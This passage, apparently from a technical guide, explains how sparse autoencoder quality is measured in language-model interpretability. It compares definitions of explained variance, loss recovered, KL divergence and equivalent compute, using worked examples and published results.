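$$\text{FVU} = \sum_t w_t \frac{e_t}{s_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{s_t}{\sum_u s_u}$$

Explained variance weights each token's ratio of error to squared distance from the mean by that token's share of the total variance. The two far tokens have weights of 49.5% each, and the two near ones about 0.5% each. For each near token, the error is half the squared distance, but this barely affects the score.

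### Other versions in use

Averaging the per-token ratios gives every token the same weight:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{e_t}{s_t}$$

In the example the ratios are 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score drops to 72.5%.

Another version computes a ratio for each of the $n$ entries of the vector and averages those:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_t (x_{tj} - \hat{x}_{tj})^2}{\sum_t (x_{tj} - \mu_j)^2}$$

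Every dimension now counts equally, even one along which the activations barely vary. In the example, the first axis has an error of 11 against a variance of 200, and the second has no error, so the average is 97.25%. This score depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, each axis has a variance of 101 and an error of 5.5, and the score drops to 94.6% for the same tokens and SAE. The other versions use only lengths and distances, which rotation doesn't change.

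*Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a report on a set of training runs, divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. Computing the variance of the error subtracts the average error first, so a constant offset in the reconstructions does not lower the score. All four errors in the example point the same way, and removing their common part raises the score to 98.8%. An SAE with a well-trained decoder bias should have little constant error, so this version and the usual one should nearly agree. They may differ more early in training or after a preprocessing mistake.

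The last version mistakenly divides by $\sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2$, without subtracting the mean. In the example, the mean has a squared length of 900, which adds 3,600 to the denominator over four tokens and raises the score to 99.7%.

| Version | Score in the example | What counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Total error over total variance | 94.6% | Tokens far from the mean |
| Average of per-token ratios | 72.5% | All tokens equally |
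| Average of per-dimension ratios | 97.25% | All dimensions equally |
| Variance of the error over total variance | 98.8% | Tokens far from the mean, ignoring constant error |
| Total error over total squared length | 99.7% | Tokens far from zero |

All five scores differ, so anyone unsure which version a library uses can pass in these four vectors and their reconstructions and compare the result with the table.

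### What omitting the mean does

The size of the inflation depends only on how long the mean vector is compared with the spread around it. With $\gamma$ as in Simon and colleagues' work on dead latents (the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations),

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

An SAE that outputs the mean for every token, with no active latents, has an FVU of 1, so its explained variance without centring is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. That is 94.7% in the four-token example and 99.6% at $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the value of $\gamma$ for AlphaFold3.

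Language models often have a smaller $\gamma$, and the inflation is then easier to miss. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research who posts as StefanHex, logged both versions while reconstructing the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, by clustering:

| Layer | Clusters | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
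| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

By this formula, the mean accounts for about 22% of the average squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Differences of three to eight points are as large as the gains many new SAE designs report, and the uncentred numbers look plausible. The original figures for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs also omitted centring.

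### Where the mean comes from

Software that processes one batch at a time often uses the batch's own mean. A set of points has its smallest total squared distance from its own mean, so the variance, and therefore the score, is never higher than it would be with the dataset mean on the same tokens. Splitting the example into the batches (40, 0), (30, 1) and (20, 0), (30, −1) gives each batch a variance of 50.5 and an error of 5.5. Both batches score 89.1%, while the four tokens together score 94.6%.

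The variance computed from a batch of $B$ independent tokens is, on average, $(B-1)/B$ times the true variance. This halves the variance for two tokens but hardly matters for 4,096 shuffled vectors. The underestimate is larger when a batch consists of one or two passages, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and subtracting the batch mean removes what they have in common.

Averaging the scores of separate batches causes a further problem. If one batch held the two far tokens and another the two near ones, their scores would be 95% and 50%, and the average would be 72.5%, exactly the per-token figure. An evaluation can avoid both problems by keeping running sums of the squared error, the vectors and their squared lengths, and dividing once at the end:

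$$\sum_t s_t = \sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}\Big\lVert \sum_t x_t \Big\rVert^2$$

In the example, this is 3,802 − 3,600 = 202. The sums need high numerical precision because the formula subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers when the mean has a large norm.

### Per-token averages in SAELens and SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) provides eight kinds of evaluation and more than 200 SAEs, and many people take their baseline figures from it. Shortly before the paper came out in March 2025, Heimersheim reported that both SAEBench and SAELens computed explained variance by averaging per-token ratios. One reader thought the code summed the errors and the variances separately. Heimersheim replied that those sums ran over the entries of each vector, and that a later line averaged the resulting ratios over tokens.

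The discussion then turned to whether this was a bug. It could be called one because the result isn't a fraction of the variance, and because a token close to the mean has a denominator close to zero. If one of the near tokens in the example had a squared distance from the mean of 0.01 instead of 1, with the same error, its ratio would be 50. The per-token score would fall to about −1,165%, while total over total would stay near 94.5%.

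Heimersheim thought the formula was less principled and could not find a natural quantity that it measured, but his impression was that people regarded it as an alternative definition. He found that the two FVUs were roughly proportional across a set of SAEs, so either would rank them in much the same way. But the ratio between the two differed between layers 3 and 4. Per-token figures can therefore be compared within a layer, but comparing them across layers, or mixing the two definitions, can give a false result. Proportionality also requires that each SAE does about equally well on tokens near the mean and far from it, or at least that the difference follows the same pattern in every SAE. A new design that improved mainly on tokens near the mean would gain much more under one formula than under the other.

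Heimersheim was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both, and expected SAELens to follow. As of May 2026, the project page for *SAE Bench* 0.6.0 didn't specify which formula that release uses. The page offers a frozen branch that reproduces the paper's results, so old and new code are both still available. Published explained-variance values should therefore be accompanied by the library version and formula. For an installed copy, the four-token test is a quicker way to identify the formula than looking for documentation.

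### The clustering result that went away

The discrepancy had misled Heimersheim until Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, pointed it out. Heimersheim had wanted to know whether a high explained variance is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. He compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which chooses a set of centre points and replaces each activation vector with the nearest one. This resembles an SAE with an L0 of 1, where each centre acts as a latent. If clustering did as well as SAEs, good reconstruction would be weak evidence that activations are sums of features.

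His first results on Pythia-70M seemed to show this, but they compared scores computed in different ways. Clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. He had computed the clustering scores as a ratio of totals, whereas the SAE scores he copied from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, were per-token averages. He had also left out the centring, which mattered less.

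When the same definition of explained variance was used for every method, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance. This was comparable to the basic SAEs and below the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. Heimersheim withdrew the original claim and described the corrected result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Engels quickly repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small with 3,072 clusters and got about 87% for clustering and 95% for an SAE with an L0 of 32.

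The corrected figures are still a useful baseline. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance at layer 3 of Pythia-70M does no better than a method that assigns each token to a single group. Heimersheim also tentatively got 70% to 85% on random data, using code he had not checked. That is impossible for Gaussian data with equal variance in all 512 of the model's dimensions, because information theory limits 16,384 cluster centres to explaining about 4%. If his result was right, the random data must have had most of its variance in a few directions, and a high score would then partly reflect how the data's variance is distributed.

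Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both describe an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. Gao et al. call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting", but its explained variance would be 100%.

### A few very large activations

A few very long vectors, such as those at the first position in GPT-2 small, can dominate total over total but not the per-token average. If the first token in a 128-token passage has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and each of the others has a squared distance of 1, the first token supplies 44% of the total variance. If the SAE reconstructs that token perfectly and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained at each of the others, total over total gives 88.8% and the per-token average gives 80.2%. The 80.2% figure better describes how the SAE does on ordinary text.

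Neither formula is reliable on its own, because one is sensitive to tokens far from the mean and the other to tokens very close to it. Excluding the first position, or reporting it separately, limits the effect of the most extreme vectors and keeps the standard definition. Position can matter well beyond the first token. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) discarded the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage because earlier tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. An evaluation on 128-token passages would use only positions they excluded.

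### Summed, averaged and normalised errors

"Mean squared error" can mean the squared error summed over each vector's entries and then averaged over tokens, or averaged over both. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, the first number is 768 times the second. Explained variance is the same either way, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same convention. If code averages the error over entries but sums the variance, an FVU of 20% becomes 0.03%, and the SAE appears to explain 99.97% of the variance.

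The convention also changes training. Averaging the squared error over entries makes it $n$ times smaller than summing it, so the same L1 coefficient penalises active latents $n$ times as heavily relative to the error. Someone who copies a coefficient from a project that sums the error needs to divide it by $n$ to keep the same balance with an averaged error.

Gao and colleagues report a normalised squared error, which is the error divided by that of always predicting the mean activation. This has the form of an FVU, but they compute it after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries and scaling the vector to length one. Scaling keeps the long vectors at the first position from carrying extra weight, but it also removes any information the model stores in length. In the example, scaling alone would turn (40, 0) and (20, 0) into the same vector, erasing the largest difference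 in the data. One minus this normalised error is therefore a different quantity from explained variance on the raw activations, and neither can be converted into the other without the activations.

Some libraries log several of these measures. The Kempner Institute's Overcomplete library has one function for $R^2$ and another for relative average L2 loss. The function names are clearer than a general label such as "reconstruction", which could mean either measure.

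### Variance and importance

Every version of the formula measures distance in activation space. Directions are weighted by how much the activations vary along them, except in the per-dimension average, which weights every axis equally. A direction's weight may be quite different from its importance to the language model. Suppose an SAE reconstructed the first axis of the example perfectly but none of the variation along the second. Its error would be 2 out of 202, for a score of 99.0%, but it would give (30, 1) and (30, −1) the same reconstruction. If the language model used the second axis to represent whether a sentence was negated, the reconstruction would lose that information.

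Explained variance can also improve with little benefit to the language model's predictions, for example when an SAE reconstructs directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied lie in such directions. Gao and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to measure the language model's loss as well, and there is some evidence that SAE errors damage predictions more than random errors of the same size.

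### What the remaining error consists of

An SAE with an explained variance of 80% could be missing many rare features, or something that no sparse dictionary can represent. The score is the same in both cases, but a larger dictionary would help only in the first. Engels and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by testing how much of the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ a linear map can predict from $x$.

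For example, if an SAE has no latent for some direction, its error along that direction is just the part of $x$ that lies there, which a linear map can predict exactly. Shrinkage would also be linearly predictable, since it makes the error a fixed share of the input, but the group checked and found that shrinkage wasn't the main cause. Errors that depend on $x$ nonlinearly, or not at all, would remain after the linear prediction is subtracted.

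They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the map on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. These figures are averages of per-dimension ratios, so they aren't exactly shares of the total error. A linear function of $x$ predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

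To find out how much variance remains after this correction, the group added the linear prediction $b^* x$ to the SAE's reconstruction and computed the FVU again:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + b^* x\big)$$

If an SAE has an FVU of 20% and the linear map predicts half of the total squared error, the nonlinear FVU is 10%. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, as long as L0 was fixed. Wider SAEs improved by reducing the linearly predictable error. In the 2025 journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the fitted curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B level off at an FVU of 0.186 for the SAE alone and 0.122 with the linear prediction added. If the fitted trend continues beyond the sizes tested, no SAE of this type with an L0 near 60 would explain more than about 81% of the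 variance at that layer, however wide it was.

When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents. This is consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features. It still harms the language model's predictions, since each part increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. Replacing the encoder's latent values with ones found by a slower search for each token reduced the nonlinear part only slightly. Predicting some of it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

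*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) offers some support for treating the linearly predictable part of the error as missing features. It trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using only medical text, 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad text, and left less linearly predictable error. A fixed number of latents can cover more of a narrow subject, so fewer directions are left without a latent. The result also means that explained variance depends on the kind of text as well as on the SAE.

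Part of the reconstruction error comes from treating each token separately. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) took standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and added to each reconstruction a weighted copy of the latents that had been active some tokens earlier. They measured the gain as one minus the new total error divided by the old, which is the usual formula with the SAE's own reconstruction as the baseline instead of the mean. Earlier latents recovered some of the missing variance, but less the further back they were. The gain disappeared when the earlier latents came from shuffled documents, so it depended on the real preceding text. A standard SAE must use some of its L0 at every token to encode context that has hardly changed since the previous token.

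## Measuring the effect on the language model's predictions

Explained variance doesn't measure whether the language model's later layers can still use a reconstruction. Evaluation software therefore also replaces the activations at one site in the model with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

### Three forward passes

Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss for a text is the average over its positions, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, and a loss of 3 nats to about 5%.

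A full evaluation runs the model three times on the same text:

1. The model runs unchanged, which gives the original loss $L_{orig}$.
2. The model runs up to the chosen site. There a hook, a small function that the software attaches to the site, takes each activation vector $x$, passes it through the SAE and writes $\hat{x}$ back in its place. The later layers compute their predictions from $\hat{x}$, which gives the spliced loss $L_{SAE}$.
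3. The hook writes a vector that carries no information about the token, usually all zeros or the average activation. This gives the ablated loss $L_{abl}$.

The hook normally replaces the vector at every position. Later attention layers therefore use reconstructions from earlier tokens too, and errors from many positions can combine, so the result also depends on passage length. If the SAE was trained on rescaled activations, the hook has to undo the rescaling before writing the result back. All three passes need to use the same text, because the loss can differ far more between two passages than between the original activations and a good SAE's reconstructions.

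Loss recovered puts the spliced loss on a scale between the other two:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{orig}}{L_{abl} - L_{orig}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss is 3 and the loss under zero ablation is 13. The SAE adds 1 nat and zero ablation adds 11, so the SAE recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%. If the baseline is instead mean ablation, with a loss of 7, the same SAE recovers 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

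Mean ablation is closer to explained variance, because both give a score of 0 to a reconstruction that is always the average. Under zero ablation, an SAE with no active latents that output the average vector for every token would have a loss of 7 in this example and recover 55%. However, anyone using mean ablation has to state which data the average comes from and whether it includes special tokens.

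A third convention uses no ablation at all. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* divides the loss increase by the original loss, so a score of 0 means that the loss has doubled:

| Baseline | Loss that counts as 0% | Score of the same SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13 | 91% |
| Mean ablation | 7 | 80% |
| Doubled original loss | 4 | 50% |

### Why percentages don't compare across sites

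Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, including which token it is reading. Zeroing the output of one MLP removes a single term from the running total, and the rest of the stream passes by untouched. The published tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues show how much this matters in Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.543 on their evaluation text. These four rows are all for Gated SAEs with about 30 to 40 active latents:

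| Site | L0 | Loss, zero ablation | Loss, SAE spliced in | Increase from the SAE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 31.8 | 30.359 | 2.648 | 0.106 | 99.6% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 36.0 | 2.588 | 2.553 | 0.011 | 76.4% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 39.7 | 2.573 | 2.545 | 0.003 | 91.0% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 27.3 | 26.111 | 3.375 | 0.832 | 96.5% |

The residual-stream SAE increases the language model's loss about ten times as much as the MLP SAE at the same layer, yet scores 23 points higher. The SAE in the last row adds 0.83 nats, about 300 times as much as the attention SAE, and still has the better percentage. The effect of zeroing MLP output also varies widely between layers, from only 0.045 nats at layer 13 to more than 23 at layer 27.

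A loss of 30 is much worse than the loss from assigning equal probability to every token. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so that loss would be ln 256,000, or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer, gives exactly this figure. Zeroing it at layer 13 gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model then makes confident wrong predictions. The 0% mark at layer 13 is therefore far worse than uniform prediction, and almost any SAE looks good by comparison.

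The percentage of loss recovered becomes unstable when ablation barely raises the loss. Zeroing the attention output at layer 13, for example, adds only 0.014 nats to the loss. Of two Gated SAEs there, the one with an L0 of 13 recovers 77% of that increase and the one with an L0 of 28 recovers 64%. The difference is less than 0.002 nats, which is too small to base a choice on.

When SAEs are compared at one site in one model on the same text, the denominator is constant, so every baseline that is worse than the original model ranks them in the same order as the raw losses do. Rajamanoharan's group made this kind of comparison between Gated and classic SAEs. They kept zero ablation for continuity with Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning, and they published all the losses, so readers can rescale the results to another baseline.

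Gao and colleagues object to using zero ablation when the score is meant to be interpreted on its own. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% by this measure, but they consider the figure uninformative because even a very poor reconstruction of the residual stream would score highly. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but readers tend to treat a percentage in an abstract as an absolute grade, and zero ablation in the residual stream is a bad baseline for that.

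### Scores above 100%

One classic SAE in the Gemma-7B tables, for the attention output at layer 27, has an L0 that rounds to 0.0 and recovers 121% of the loss. With practically no latents active, its reconstruction is just the decoder bias, which is the same vector for every token. The loss with this SAE in place is 2.429, below the original 2.543.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their data, which differed from Gemma's training text. At this site, replacing the activations with their average lowered the loss on that data, and the SAE had in effect learned to do this. Mean ablation would not have fixed the metric here, because when the ablated loss is lower than the original, the denominator is negative and an SAE that makes predictions worse scores above 100%.

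Splicing in an SAE can also lower the loss in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found this at some layers. An SAE is meant to reproduce the model's activations, including the ones that lead to mistakes, so a score above 100% is a reason to check the evaluation data and shouldn't count as a better-than-perfect reconstruction.

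### Averaging ratios or dividing sums

Like explained variance, loss recovered can mean either an average of per-item ratios or a ratio of totals. AI Safety Foundation's documentation page *Reconstruction score metric* defines the score as the average of the ratios for each validation item, but the code below that definition sums each of the three losses over all items and divides once at the end.

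Suppose one item has losses of 2, 3 and 13 (original, spliced and ablated) and another has 4, 4.5 and 5. Their individual scores are 91% and 50%, which average to 70%. Calculating one score from the total losses of 6, 7.5 and 18 gives 87.5%. The example in the documentation doesn't show this difference because each of its three items has losses of 2, 3 and 5, so both methods give 66.7%.

The code's method is better here because ablation sometimes barely changes the loss on a single item, or even lowers it. An item with a loss of 3 originally, 3.1 with the SAE and 3.01 with ablation would score −900%. An item with losses of 5, 5.5 and 4.5 would score 200%, although the SAE made the prediction worse. A few such items can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing sums avoids this as long as ablation clearly raises the total loss. Averaging the scores of separate batches brings part of the problem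 back, as it does with explained variance, so it is safer to log the three losses themselves.

### Equivalent training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to express the spliced loss, which is the model's loss with the SAE in place, as the compute needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE, this was only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss.

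The conversion needs a scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $C'$ is the compute at which the curve reaches the spliced loss, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{orig} - E}{L_{SAE} - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

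With invented values of $E = 1.7$ and $b = 0.15$, an SAE that adds 0.1 nats to a model's loss of 2 leaves the equivalent of $(0.3/0.4)^{6.67}$, or 15%, of its training compute. The earlier SAE, which raised the loss from 2 to 3 and recovered 91%, leaves about 0.006%. In a weaker model with a loss of 4, adding 0.1 nats leaves 75%. Reducing the loss by a given amount takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor, so the same number of nats represents far more training in a good model than in a poor one. Neither loss recovered nor the raw increase reflects this.

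Besides the SAE and its model, calculating the figure requires a curve fitted to smaller models trained on similar data in a similar way. These models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and some open families, such as Pythia, already include a range of sizes. Fitting the curve accurately is harder. For an increase of 0.1 nats in the example, changing $E$ from 1.7 to 1.5 and leaving $b$ alone doubles the answer from 15% to 30%. The figure also compares only losses, and a spliced GPT-4 may make quite different mistakes from a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

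Converting losses to equivalent compute doesn't make sites comparable either. An SAE on one attention output will usually appear to lose less compute than one on the residual stream, because the model's predictions depend less on a single attention output. If the model is important, equivalent compute is worth calculating once for the finished SAE. The training log only needs the raw losses, which anyone who has the curve of loss against compute can convert later.

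### Loss increase and KL divergence

The raw loss increase, $L_{SAE} - L_{orig}$, can be computed without an ablation or a scaling law. Gao et al. call it delta cross-entropy. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the primary measure of fidelity and explained variance as a secondary one. An increase of $\Delta$ nats multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by $e^{-\Delta}$, so an increase of 0.1 nats reduces that probability to about 90% of its original value, and an increase of 1 nat reduces it to about 37%.

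Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so changes in the rest of the prediction can go unnoticed. Suppose the model gives Paris 50%, London 40% and Rome 10%, and with the SAE in place it gives Paris 50%, London 10% and Rome 40%. If the next token is "Paris", the loss hasn't changed at all. KL divergence compares the whole of both distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

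Here $P$ is the original prediction, $Q$ is the spliced one, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. For the three cities, the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only if the two predictions are identical, so the Gemma SAE that scored 121% would not look better than perfect by this measure.

If the text followed the model's own probabilities, the average loss increase would equal the average KL divergence. The two differ where the model's predictions are systematically wrong, as Gemma's were on unfamiliar data. KL divergence is therefore the better test of whether an SAE preserves the model's behaviour, while the loss increase is better for measuring how much useful performance remains. Logging both takes almost no extra compute, since they use the same two passes. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the KL divergence, so a published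 figure should include the direction. KL divergence also has no natural scale across models, and 0.1 nats may represent much more lost structure in a strong model than in a weak one.

### Errors of the same size with different effects

Explained variance and the loss increase often improve together. Gao's group found that, at a fixed L0, squared error and the loss increase followed a clean power law as their SAEs grew. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other designs did, so the relationship has to be fitted separately for each design. The relationship also stopped holding when they changed $k$ after training.

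A first-order approximation shows where the two can part. Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss with respect to $x$. Then

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

Squared error depends only on the length of $\delta$, while the loss also depends on its direction. To first order, an error of a given length raises the loss most when it points along $g$ and leaves the loss unchanged when it is perpendicular to $g$. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a related point with a two-dimensional example, in which two reconstructions have the same squared error and an L0 of 1, but each preserves a different coordinate better.

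A few high-variance directions can widen the gap. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but one direction held nearly all of that variance, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compared TopK SAEs for the middle layers of two Pythia models, with eight active latents each. Explained variance was 81% in the 70-million-parameter model and 96% in the 410-million-parameter model, but the SAE increased the language model's loss by 66% in the smaller model and 77% in the larger. Explained variance was higher in the larger model because the variance of its activations was 18 times as large, while the squared error per token was nearly four times as large.

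The evidence that larger models fare worse is weak, because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. When the author retrained the SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the order reversed: the increase was 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. The 96% figure is still a useful warning, because a user who logged only explained variance would have thought that SAE was nearly finished.

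In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested more directly whether the direction of the error matters, using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small. For each activation vector, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. The two have the same squared error, but in the residual stream, substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much on average, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, and neither did errors building up across positions, because the gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the vector at just one token.

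Gurnee called these errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison favored the random points. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Many of them may have been mostly in directions that have little effect on the model.

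Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Both kinds of error changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, but the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, it was close for SAEs across a wide range of L0 values.

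The second study explains most of the puzzle, since SAE errors seem to harm predictions about as much as one would expect from errors that resemble ordinary variation in the activations. Squared error is still an unreliable guide to that harm, because both experiments found that two errors of the same length can differ several-fold in their effect on predictions. If an SAE captured what the model uses and omitted only what it doesn't use, its errors should also harm predictions less than random errors with realistic covariance, but the errors of these SAEs generally didn't.

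### Training on the model's output

If the effect on predictions matters more than squared error, the SAE can be trained on that effect directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replaced the reconstruction term in the loss with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. They kept the usual L1 penalty and updated only the SAE's weights.

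On GPT-2 small, with an original loss of 3.139, these end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the loss increase of standard ones at the same L0. The group then compared three SAEs with similar loss increases at layer 6:

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, plus later-layer reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

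The end-to-end SAE needed well under half as many active latents as the standard one, but it reconstructed the activations much worse at layer 6 and every later layer. The model reached similar predictions from different internal states, perhaps by a different computation. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. A low spliced loss therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the model normally uses.

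The third SAE in the table addresses this by adding the squared error at all later layers to its training loss, which penalises the SAE if it sends the computation along a different route. It kept most of the gain in L0, and its errors in the later layers were close to those of the standard SAE. Its latents were also similar across seeds, and automated interpretability scores showed no sign that they had become harder to understand. However, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

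Lee and Heimersheim found another difference when they lengthened the error vectors of these SAEs at layer 6. For both end-to-end types, the effect on predictions stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so the end-to-end SAEs made large errors in directions that have little effect on predictions, at least up to a point. Their individual latents did not influence the output more than those of standard SAEs, which was surprising because end-to-end training targets influence on the output.

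In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. KL divergence and squared error can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so the code rescales the KL term in every batch to match the squared error and then averages the two. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, adding the KL term closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the loss with the SAE spliced in and the model's original loss. The resulting loss matched or beat that of full end-to-end training at most levels of sparsity, but was worse with only 20 active latents.

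Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. Cross-entropy was almost the same as with the combined loss, but squared error was significantly worse. A user who logged only loss recovered would therefore have seen almost no difference between the two SAEs. Logging only explained variance would hide most of the benefit of the fine-tuning.

Much of the correctable damage seems to have a simple cause. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Small adapters placed after the SAE captured about 60%, and adding them to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned gave little further gain. A design that beats another by a third of the loss gap may therefore have better latents, or it may only have less of this easily corrected error. Giving both SAEs the same short fine-tuning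 before comparing them would help separate the two explanations.

### Adapting the model to a fixed SAE

The loss can also improve without any change to the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) freezes the SAE and fine-tunes the language model around it using LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and trains only $A$ and $B$. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap.

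If the adapters are only in layers after the SAE, fine-tuning them doesn't change the activations the SAE receives. Its L0, explained variance and latents stay the same, and only the spliced loss changes. The loss increase therefore measures how well a reconstruction suits the layers that process it, and part of the increase comes from those layers not being adapted to the SAE's errors. Information that seemed lost may still be present in the reconstruction in a form that the original layers can't use.

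Adapters in earlier layers complicate the comparison because they change the SAE's input. Karvonen points out that in designs other than TopK, these adapters can "cheat" by altering how many latents fire. Any loss measured with adapters describes a modified model, which may be acceptable for building a more readable system but is a drawback for explaining the original one. It shouldn't appear in the same table as losses measured without adapters.

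### Splicing in several SAEs

Studying how latents in different layers interact requires an SAE at each of those layers, but their individual scores don't determine how well the model works with all of them in place. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compare the loss increase from replacing a set of layers together with the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B, the sum greatly overstated the joint increase, especially at low L0.

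Their own method uses the fact that much of a layer's activation is carried forward from earlier layers. They fit a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to the next and train the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the full activation, they add the map's prediction to the SAE's output.

At four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these residualised SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). But they gave a lower loss when each SAE received activations from an unmodified run of the model. With 320 active latents per SAE, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model.

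The result was less clear when the SAEs ran one after another in a single pass, so that each later SAE received activations already changed by the earlier ones. Ordinary SAEs then did better at very low L0, but the residualised ones overtook them at L0 values of 160 and 320. The choice between the two designs can therefore depend on whether the SAEs are evaluated on clean or altered activations. The evaluation on altered activations is the relevant one for anyone who intends to use several SAEs in the same run of the model.

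## Reproducing someone else's numbers: the GPT-2 case

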